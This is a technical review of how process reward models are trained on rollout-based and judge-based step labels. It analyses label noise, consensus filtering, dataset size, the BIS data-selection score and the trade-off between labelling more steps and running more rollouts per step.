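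A user who only needs to accept or reject solutions can choose a cutoff from labelled examples without converting scores to probabilities. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) did this with a Qwen PRM, choosing a cutoff that accepted 5% of wrong solutions. This cutoff accepted 54% of correct solutions on hard MATH500 problems, but only 3% on hard problems from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. No other cutoff would fix this, because the PRM could not separate right from wrong answers on the hard GPQA problems.

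Correcting scores can take far fewer labels when they are meant to predict correctness instead of a particular model's success rate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used 100 labels to reduce the expected calibration error of a judge model's step scores from 0.073 to 0.011. The same correction also worked in other domains except code, where the judge was overconfident, as it was on hard mathematics problems.

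## Whether more data helps, and under which labels

A larger training set removes some of the error in step labels and leaves the rest. Suppose a PRM cannot tell n sound steps apart, and the completer succeeds from each with probability r. The right score for correctness is 1. If the PRM learns the average soft label, its expected squared error is:

(1 − r)² + r(1 − r)/(nN)

The first term is the gap between the success rate and correctness, which depends on neither n nor N. The second is sampling noise, which shrinks as n grows. With r = 0.5 and eight rollouts per step, increasing the number of steps from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error from 0.018 to 0.0018, but the gap stays at 0.5.

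For hard labels, the chance h of at least m successes takes the place of r:

(1 − h)² + h(1 − h)/n

If r = 0.2 and N = 8, the gap is 0.17 under the any-success rule and 0.94 with a cutoff of 4. Changing the cutoff or the number of rollouts changes this gap, but adding steps does not.

A constant gap between success rate and correctness would do little harm. If every sound step had a success rate of 0.5 and every wrong step 0.1, a threshold of 0.3 would separate them. The gap becomes a problem when it varies with something other than correctness, such as the difficulty of the problem or the form of the answer. In the multimodal data that Li and colleagues used, steps from the geometry dataset GeoQA+ have an average success rate of 0.85 when the problems are multiple-choice and 0.57 when the answers are open. Lucky guesses probably explain part of this difference, and adding more GeoQA+ problems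 would not remove it.

Wrong reference answers cause another error that more data cannot average out. *SCAN* reports that adding synthetic problems from Numina-Math, a public collection, made its PRM significantly worse. The paper suggests that many of these problems were unsolvable or had incorrect answers. Xie and colleagues argue that methods that, like SCAN, clean their labels using rollouts from a fixed completer have a related limit, because more rollouts will only repeat the completer's systematic mistakes.

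### Label sources and dataset size

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on four datasets of different sizes. These are their F1 scores on ProcessBench, with the average over all four parts in the last column:

| Source of labels | Training solutions | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 13.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.4 | 40.1 |
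| Language-model judge, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels had the least data and the highest average score. Its training set, PRM800K, covers only problems from MATH, yet the model's advantage was large on the harder OlympiadBench problems.

On the same 860,000 solutions, the judge's labels gave worse results than rollout labels on GSM8K and much better results on OlympiadBench. This fits the idea that rollout labels can mark a correct step as wrong because the problem is hard. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is far larger than the 7-billion-parameter PRM. It scored 61.2 when it judged the ProcessBench solutions itself, higher than the PRM trained on its labels.

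Zhang and colleagues take the rise from 28.9 to 40.1 between the two rollout datasets as a sign that more data still helps. But the datasets also differ in their problems, the models that wrote the solutions, and the completers, any of which could account for the rise.

The Qwen team's own larger set offers a better comparison. Their any-success PRM averaged 40.2 when trained on 3 million solutions, almost the same as with 860,000. Its best-of-8 accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 65.9% with the smaller set. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because the smaller set used solutions only from Qwen2-Math models, while the larger one also included solutions from Qwen2.5-Math.

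The detailed results suggest that the PRM learned more about the labels from the extra data, but not more about correctness. Its GSM8K score rose from 74.0 to 77.0, but the share of error-free solutions it approved fell from 41.3% to 28.0% on OlympiadBench and from 54.4% to 41.9% on Omni-MATH. We would expect this pattern if the PRM had learned more thoroughly that hard problems tend to receive low labels.

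*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* tests the effect of dataset size more closely. It compares Epic50k, its own set of 50,000 steps, with random subsets of *Math-Shepherd* and PRM800K that start at 50,000 steps. The researchers trained each PRM from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and used it to choose among 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem. Epic50k beat *Math-Shepherd* subsets of every size tested, and PRM800K overtook it only beyond 500,000 steps.

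Epic50k differs from *Math-Shepherd* in several ways that could explain this. About half its steps are incorrect. Two completers produced its rollouts, and the team chose solutions that differed from one another. A step counts as correct only if the completers' success rate after it is more than half their rate at the start of the problem, so a single lucky rollout is often not enough. The experiment shows that more *Math-Shepherd* data could not make up for these differences, but it doesn't show which of them mattered. It also measures only the choice of final answers.

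### How consensus filtering works

The consensus filter that Zhang and colleagues used has four stages:

1. The completer runs eight rollouts from each step, and the any-success rule labels the steps. The first 0 marks the first error. If there is no 0, the solution counts as error-free.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads the same solution and checks each step. The first step it rejects is its own estimate of where the solution goes wrong.
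3. The pipeline compares the two. If they name the same step, or both find no error, it keeps the solution. Otherwise it discards the whole solution.
4. The PRM trains on the solutions that remain.

In the four-step example, the any-success rule puts the first error at step 4. If the judge puts it at step 3, the filter discards the solution, even though both methods accept steps 1 and 2 and find an error later.

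Agreement is useful because two methods that fail for different reasons will seldom pick the same wrong place. Suppose the rollouts find the right place in 50% of solutions and the judge does so in 60%. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over five other places, they will agree on the right place in 30% of solutions and on a wrong one in 4%. The filter then keeps 34% of the solutions, and about 88% of those have the right label. In practice, both methods should do worse on hard problems, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent and the gain is probably smaller. The filter may also leave fewer hard problems in the training set.

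The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Training on the smaller set takes less computation, but producing it requires both rollouts and judgements for all 860,000 solutions. At this size, using the judge alone would have given a similar score with less computation overall.

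Filtering seems to help more with larger datasets. When Zhang and colleagues filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million, the hard-label PRM scored 66.5 on ProcessBench, about 20 points higher than with a filtered set of roughly 340,000. Without filtering, the score did not change over the same increase in raw data. The two filtered sets contain different solutions, so size may not explain the whole rise, but the contrast suggests that extra data helps more after shared label errors are removed.

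The same filter helped soft labels much less. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for a PRM trained on the judge's labels for all 3 million solutions, so it is also unclear how much the rollouts contributed.

### Random subsets of the multimodal data

Li and colleagues measured the effect of dataset size more directly. They took random subsets of the 565,000 solutions in the VisualPRM training set, taking the same share from each of its 38 sources, and trained on each one once with any-success labels. They also trained on subsets of the same sizes chosen by a formula, the Balanced-Information Score (BIS). The table shows micro-averaged F1 on VisualProcessBench.

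| Share of solutions | InternVL2.5-8B, random | InternVL2.5-8B, BIS | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.34 | 64.51 | 53.54 | 64.42 |
| 10% | 62.86 | 65.46 | 61.99 | 64.63 |
| 15% | 63.27 | 64.98 | 59.82 | 65.29 |
| 25% | 63.37 | 65.46 | 64.44 | 65.53 |
| 35% | 63.52 | 64.98 | 64.77 | 65.69 |
| 50% | 64.02 | 65.00 | 64.54 | 65.02 |
| 100% | 65.12 | – | 65.57 | – |

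Without PRM training, InternVL2.5-8B scored 52.28, so training on a random 5% of the data, about 28,000 solutions, gave it 86% of the improvement from the full set. Qwen2.5-VL-7B levelled off later, with only about a quarter of the full improvement from a random 5% and 93% from 25%.

The full set helped even less when the PRM was used to choose among 16 solutions. Averaged over four benchmarks, InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy was 32.5% without a PRM, 37.0% with a PRM trained on all the data, 37.1% with one trained on a random quarter, and 38.4% with one trained on the quarter that BIS selected.

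Li and colleagues interpret the early levelling off as a sign that much of the data is redundant. The score would also level off early if the labels limited it, because extra solutions labelled by the same rule repeat the same systematic errors. The curves alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### The argument from an error bound

To explain the curves, Li and colleagues use a standard result about stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training a model in small updates. It limits the excess loss, which is how much worse the trained model's expected loss is than the lowest loss it could reach:

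expected excess loss ≤ C₁/√n + C₂/√T

Here n is the number of independent training steps in the data, T is the number of updates, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Noisy labels make each update less reliable, which raises C₂. Li and colleagues argue that with 3.17 million labelled steps, the first term is already small, so noise in the updates causes most of the remaining error.

Keeping a random quarter of the data doubles the first term. If the model trains for four passes over that quarter, T and the second term stay the same. With only one pass, T also falls to a quarter, so the whole bound doubles. Li and colleagues reply that the error on the full data is so low that doubling it makes little practical difference.

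The derivation rests on four assumptions:

- The PRM's internal representation of each step has a limited size.
- A logistic formula with fixed weights gives the exact probability that a step is correct.
- The loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) within a bounded region.
- Training uses independent samples, updates of limited variance, and a step size that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

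Fine-tuning a large neural network does not meet these conditions. Its loss is not bowl-shaped, and Li and colleagues used a different optimiser and schedule. Steps from one solution are not independent, because an early mistake affects every later label. The effective n must therefore be below 3.17 million, by an unknown amount.

They also do not measure C₁ or C₂, so the claim that the second term dominates is a hypothesis. One of their experiments is evidence against it. If too few updates had been the main limit, four passes over a random quarter of the data should have nearly matched one pass over all of it. Instead, the PRM began to overfit slightly, its score fell late in training, and a moderate gap to the full-data result remained.

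The bound also gives little guidance on which label is better, because it compares the trained model with the best possible fit to its training target. If that target is systematically wrong, a model can have almost no excess loss and still score steps badly.

### Choosing solutions by their labels

BIS ranks solutions using the rollout counts that the dataset already contains:

BIS = [p(1 − p) + α] · R

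Here p is the share of a solution's steps with at least one successful rollout, and R is the average soft label of those steps. If no step has a successful rollout, R is 1. The constant α, normally 0.05, keeps solutions with uniform labels from scoring zero. Li and colleagues rank the solutions within each source and keep the highest-scoring ones.

In the four-step example, p is 0.75 and R is 0.54, so the score is 0.13. A solution whose rollouts all succeed has p = 1 and R = 1 and scores only 0.05. One of the highest-scoring examples in the paper, at 0.26, has four steps with success rates around 0.9, followed by six from which every rollout fails.

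With InternVL2.5-8B, training on the 10% of solutions ranked highest by BIS gave an F1 of 65.46, compared with 62.86 for a random 10% and 65.12 for the full set. The lead over the random subset is fairly convincing, because BIS also beat random selection at every other subset size and on both models. The 0.34-point lead over the full set could easily be chance. With a 25% subset, changing α from 0.05 to 0.02 or 0.08 lowered the score by about 0.6 points, and the team compared these values on the test benchmark.

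Selecting data by BIS shortens training but doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed. Li and colleagues matched the full-data score after about 50 updates instead of 1,100. Computing BIS first requires 16 rollouts from each of the 3.17 million steps, or about 51 million in total.

Their theoretical case for the formula starts from how informative a single step is. If a step is correct with probability q, they measure its information by q(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.5. They cannot observe q, so they use p(1 − p) for the whole solution instead. If noise flips a share η of the labels, the useful part of the signal shrinks to (1 − 4η)q(1 − q), so they multiply the mixture of labels by the labels' reliability.

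Substituting p for q is the weak point. A solution with four obviously correct steps followed by six obviously wrong ones has p(1 − p) = 0.24, although no step is uncertain. Li and colleagues show that the mix of correct and wrong steps in a solution puts an upper limit on the steps' average uncertainty, but the true average can be far lower.

A simpler explanation is that BIS finds more errors. Only 3.57% of the training steps are negative, whereas people marked about 32% of the steps in VisualProcessBench as incorrect, leaving aside those they called neutral. The other 25% subsets support this explanation:

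| How the 25% was chosen | F1, InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|
| BIS | 65.46 |
| Solutions with both labels first | 64.70 |
| Lowest average success rate | 64.18 |
| Random | 63.37 |
| Highest R | 62.75 |

Choosing solutions for reliability alone did worse than choosing at random, probably because it favours solutions with few errors. The two subsets with many errors, in 11% and 12.6% of their steps, both beat the random one. Reliability seems to help once there are enough errors, since BIS beat the subset chosen for mixed labels by 0.76 points. Training on the full data with extra weight on negative steps would show how much of the benefit comes from the balance of labels alone.

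Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored almost 11 points higher with the 5% BIS subset than with a random 5%. Both runs used 55 updates, so the small number of updates does not explain the poor result with the random subset. However, mixed solutions make up only 7.67% of the data, so at least two-thirds of the solutions in any 25% subset must have uniform labels. This may be why larger BIS subsets brought little further improvement.

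BIS uses the success fraction to help decide which any-success labels to trust, although Li and colleagues found that the fraction made a worse training target than the any-success label.

### What to do with weak positive labels

In the multimodal study, positive labels based on one or two successful rollouts are often wrong, yet labelling those steps negative lowers the score. Some of these steps are mistakes that the rollouts repaired, but others are correct steps in hard problems, and relabelling them all puts the correct ones in the much smaller negative class.

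Dropping the weak positives avoids both kinds of wrong label. In cross-entropy training, this only requires leaving their terms out of the loss, so the steps can still serve as context for later ones. But the PRM then learns from fewer sound steps in hard problems, which could make it mark more sound steps there as wrong.

BIS tests this option only indirectly, because it drops whole solutions. In one of the paper's examples, six of a solution's nine steps have one successful rollout in sixteen, and the other three have none. Several steps contain plain mistakes in geometry or arithmetic. The solution scores 0.017, so BIS would probably drop it. Another solution has three steps with success rates between 0.56 and 0.69 and a fourth with 0.0625. It scores 0.15, three times the score of a solution whose rollouts all succeed. BIS would probably keep it, including the fourth step with its label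 of 1.

A direct test would train on the same solutions three times, with the weak positives labelled 1, labelled 0 and left out.

### More steps or more rollouts per step

Rollouts take a lot of compute. As the SCAN team point out, running eight rollouts from each step of a ten-step solution means 80 rollouts in total. With a fixed budget, labelling more steps leaves fewer rollouts for each one, which makes the labels less precise.

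For soft labels, the calculation favours more steps. Take a group of steps that look alike to the PRM but have somewhat different success rates. Let v be the variance of those rates, and w the average of r(1 − r). With n steps and N rollouts each, the variance of the average label is:

(v + w/N)/n

Suppose the rates average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so v = 0.04 and w = 0.21. With 8,000 rollouts, running eight from each of 1,000 steps gives a standard error of 0.0081, while running one from each of 8,000 steps gives 0.0056.

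New steps also cost something to produce. If each costs as much as c rollouts, the best number of rollouts per step is:

N = √(cw/v)

Writing a ten-step solution takes about as much compute as two rollouts of average length, since most rollouts start partway through a solution. So c is about 0.2, and the best N is about 1. If problems with reliable answers are scarce and a new step takes as many resources as ten rollouts, the best N rises to about 7. The calculation assumes that the new steps are independent, so they should come from new problems where possible, not from more solutions to the same ones.

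For hard labels, N also changes what the label means. The table shows the any-success rule with a budget of 32,000 rollouts, for a sound step with a success rate of 0.2 and a wrong step with a success rate of 0.05:

| Rollouts per step | Steps labelled | Sound step labelled wrong | Wrong step labelled correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 80% | 5% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 41% | 19% |
| 8 | 4,000 | 17% | 34% |
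| 16 | 2,000 | 3% | 56% |
| 32 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 81% |

With one rollout per step, hard and soft labels are identical, and both equal the step's success rate on average. With more rollouts, a team using hard labels has to choose the number of rollouts per step and the cutoff together, based on which kind of labeling mistake it can tolerate, before spending the rest of the budget on more steps.

Theory on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from a reward based on people's preferences, also favours breadth. If every rollout takes the same compute, the error bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) strongly favours more prompts over more rollouts per prompt. If reading each prompt also takes compute, the best number of rollouts per prompt grows with the two-thirds power of the ratio of compute for reading a prompt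 to compute for writing a rollout. If that ratio rose eightfold, the best number of rollouts would quadruple. This is only an analogy for PRM training, because the analysis does not involve step labels or cutoffs.

Labels based on ratios need more rollouts on hard problems. The Epic50k team start with 16 rollouts from the beginning of each problem and add more until each completer has succeeded at least ten times. If a completer solves the problem 10% of the time, this takes about 100 rollouts. This adaptive sampling and a binary search that starts earlier in the solution for harder problems together reduced annotation work by 64% compared with checking every step in order.

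They also try to get more information from each rollout by weighting it according to how likely the model was to write it. But their formula uses the logarithm of perplexity as the weight, which is higher for less likely text, so unlikely rollouts count for more. It is not clear that this makes the estimate less noisy.

### Hard and soft labels as the data grows

Testing whether more data favours one kind of label requires training hard-label and soft-label PRMs on the same subsets at several sizes. Zhang and colleagues compared the two labels on 3 million unfiltered solutions and 1.5 million filtered ones, so data quality changed along with size. Li and colleagues compared them only on the full dataset and used any-success labels for all their subsets.

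SCAN comes closest to comparing how hard and soft labels scale with data. It plots curves for different numbers of soft-labelled steps before the first 0, ranging from none, which gives hard labels, to the whole solution, which gives soft labels. The paper says that soft labels throughout add noise and hinder scaling, but it cites Zhang and colleagues for this, and it is unclear from the paper whether the SCAN team ran that setting themselves. The curves also appear to follow the score during training, so they combine the effect of more data with that of more updates.

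The disadvantage of soft labels should shrink as the number of labeled steps grows if it comes mainly from sampling noise, but remain if soft labels measure the wrong thing. The multimodal results point towards the second explanation. With InternVL2.5-8B, soft labels on all 565,000 solutions scored 61.54, below the 63.34 that any-success labels reached with a random 5% of them. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, soft labels on the full set scored 62.23, about the same as any-success labels on a random 10% and two points below any-success labels on a random 25%.
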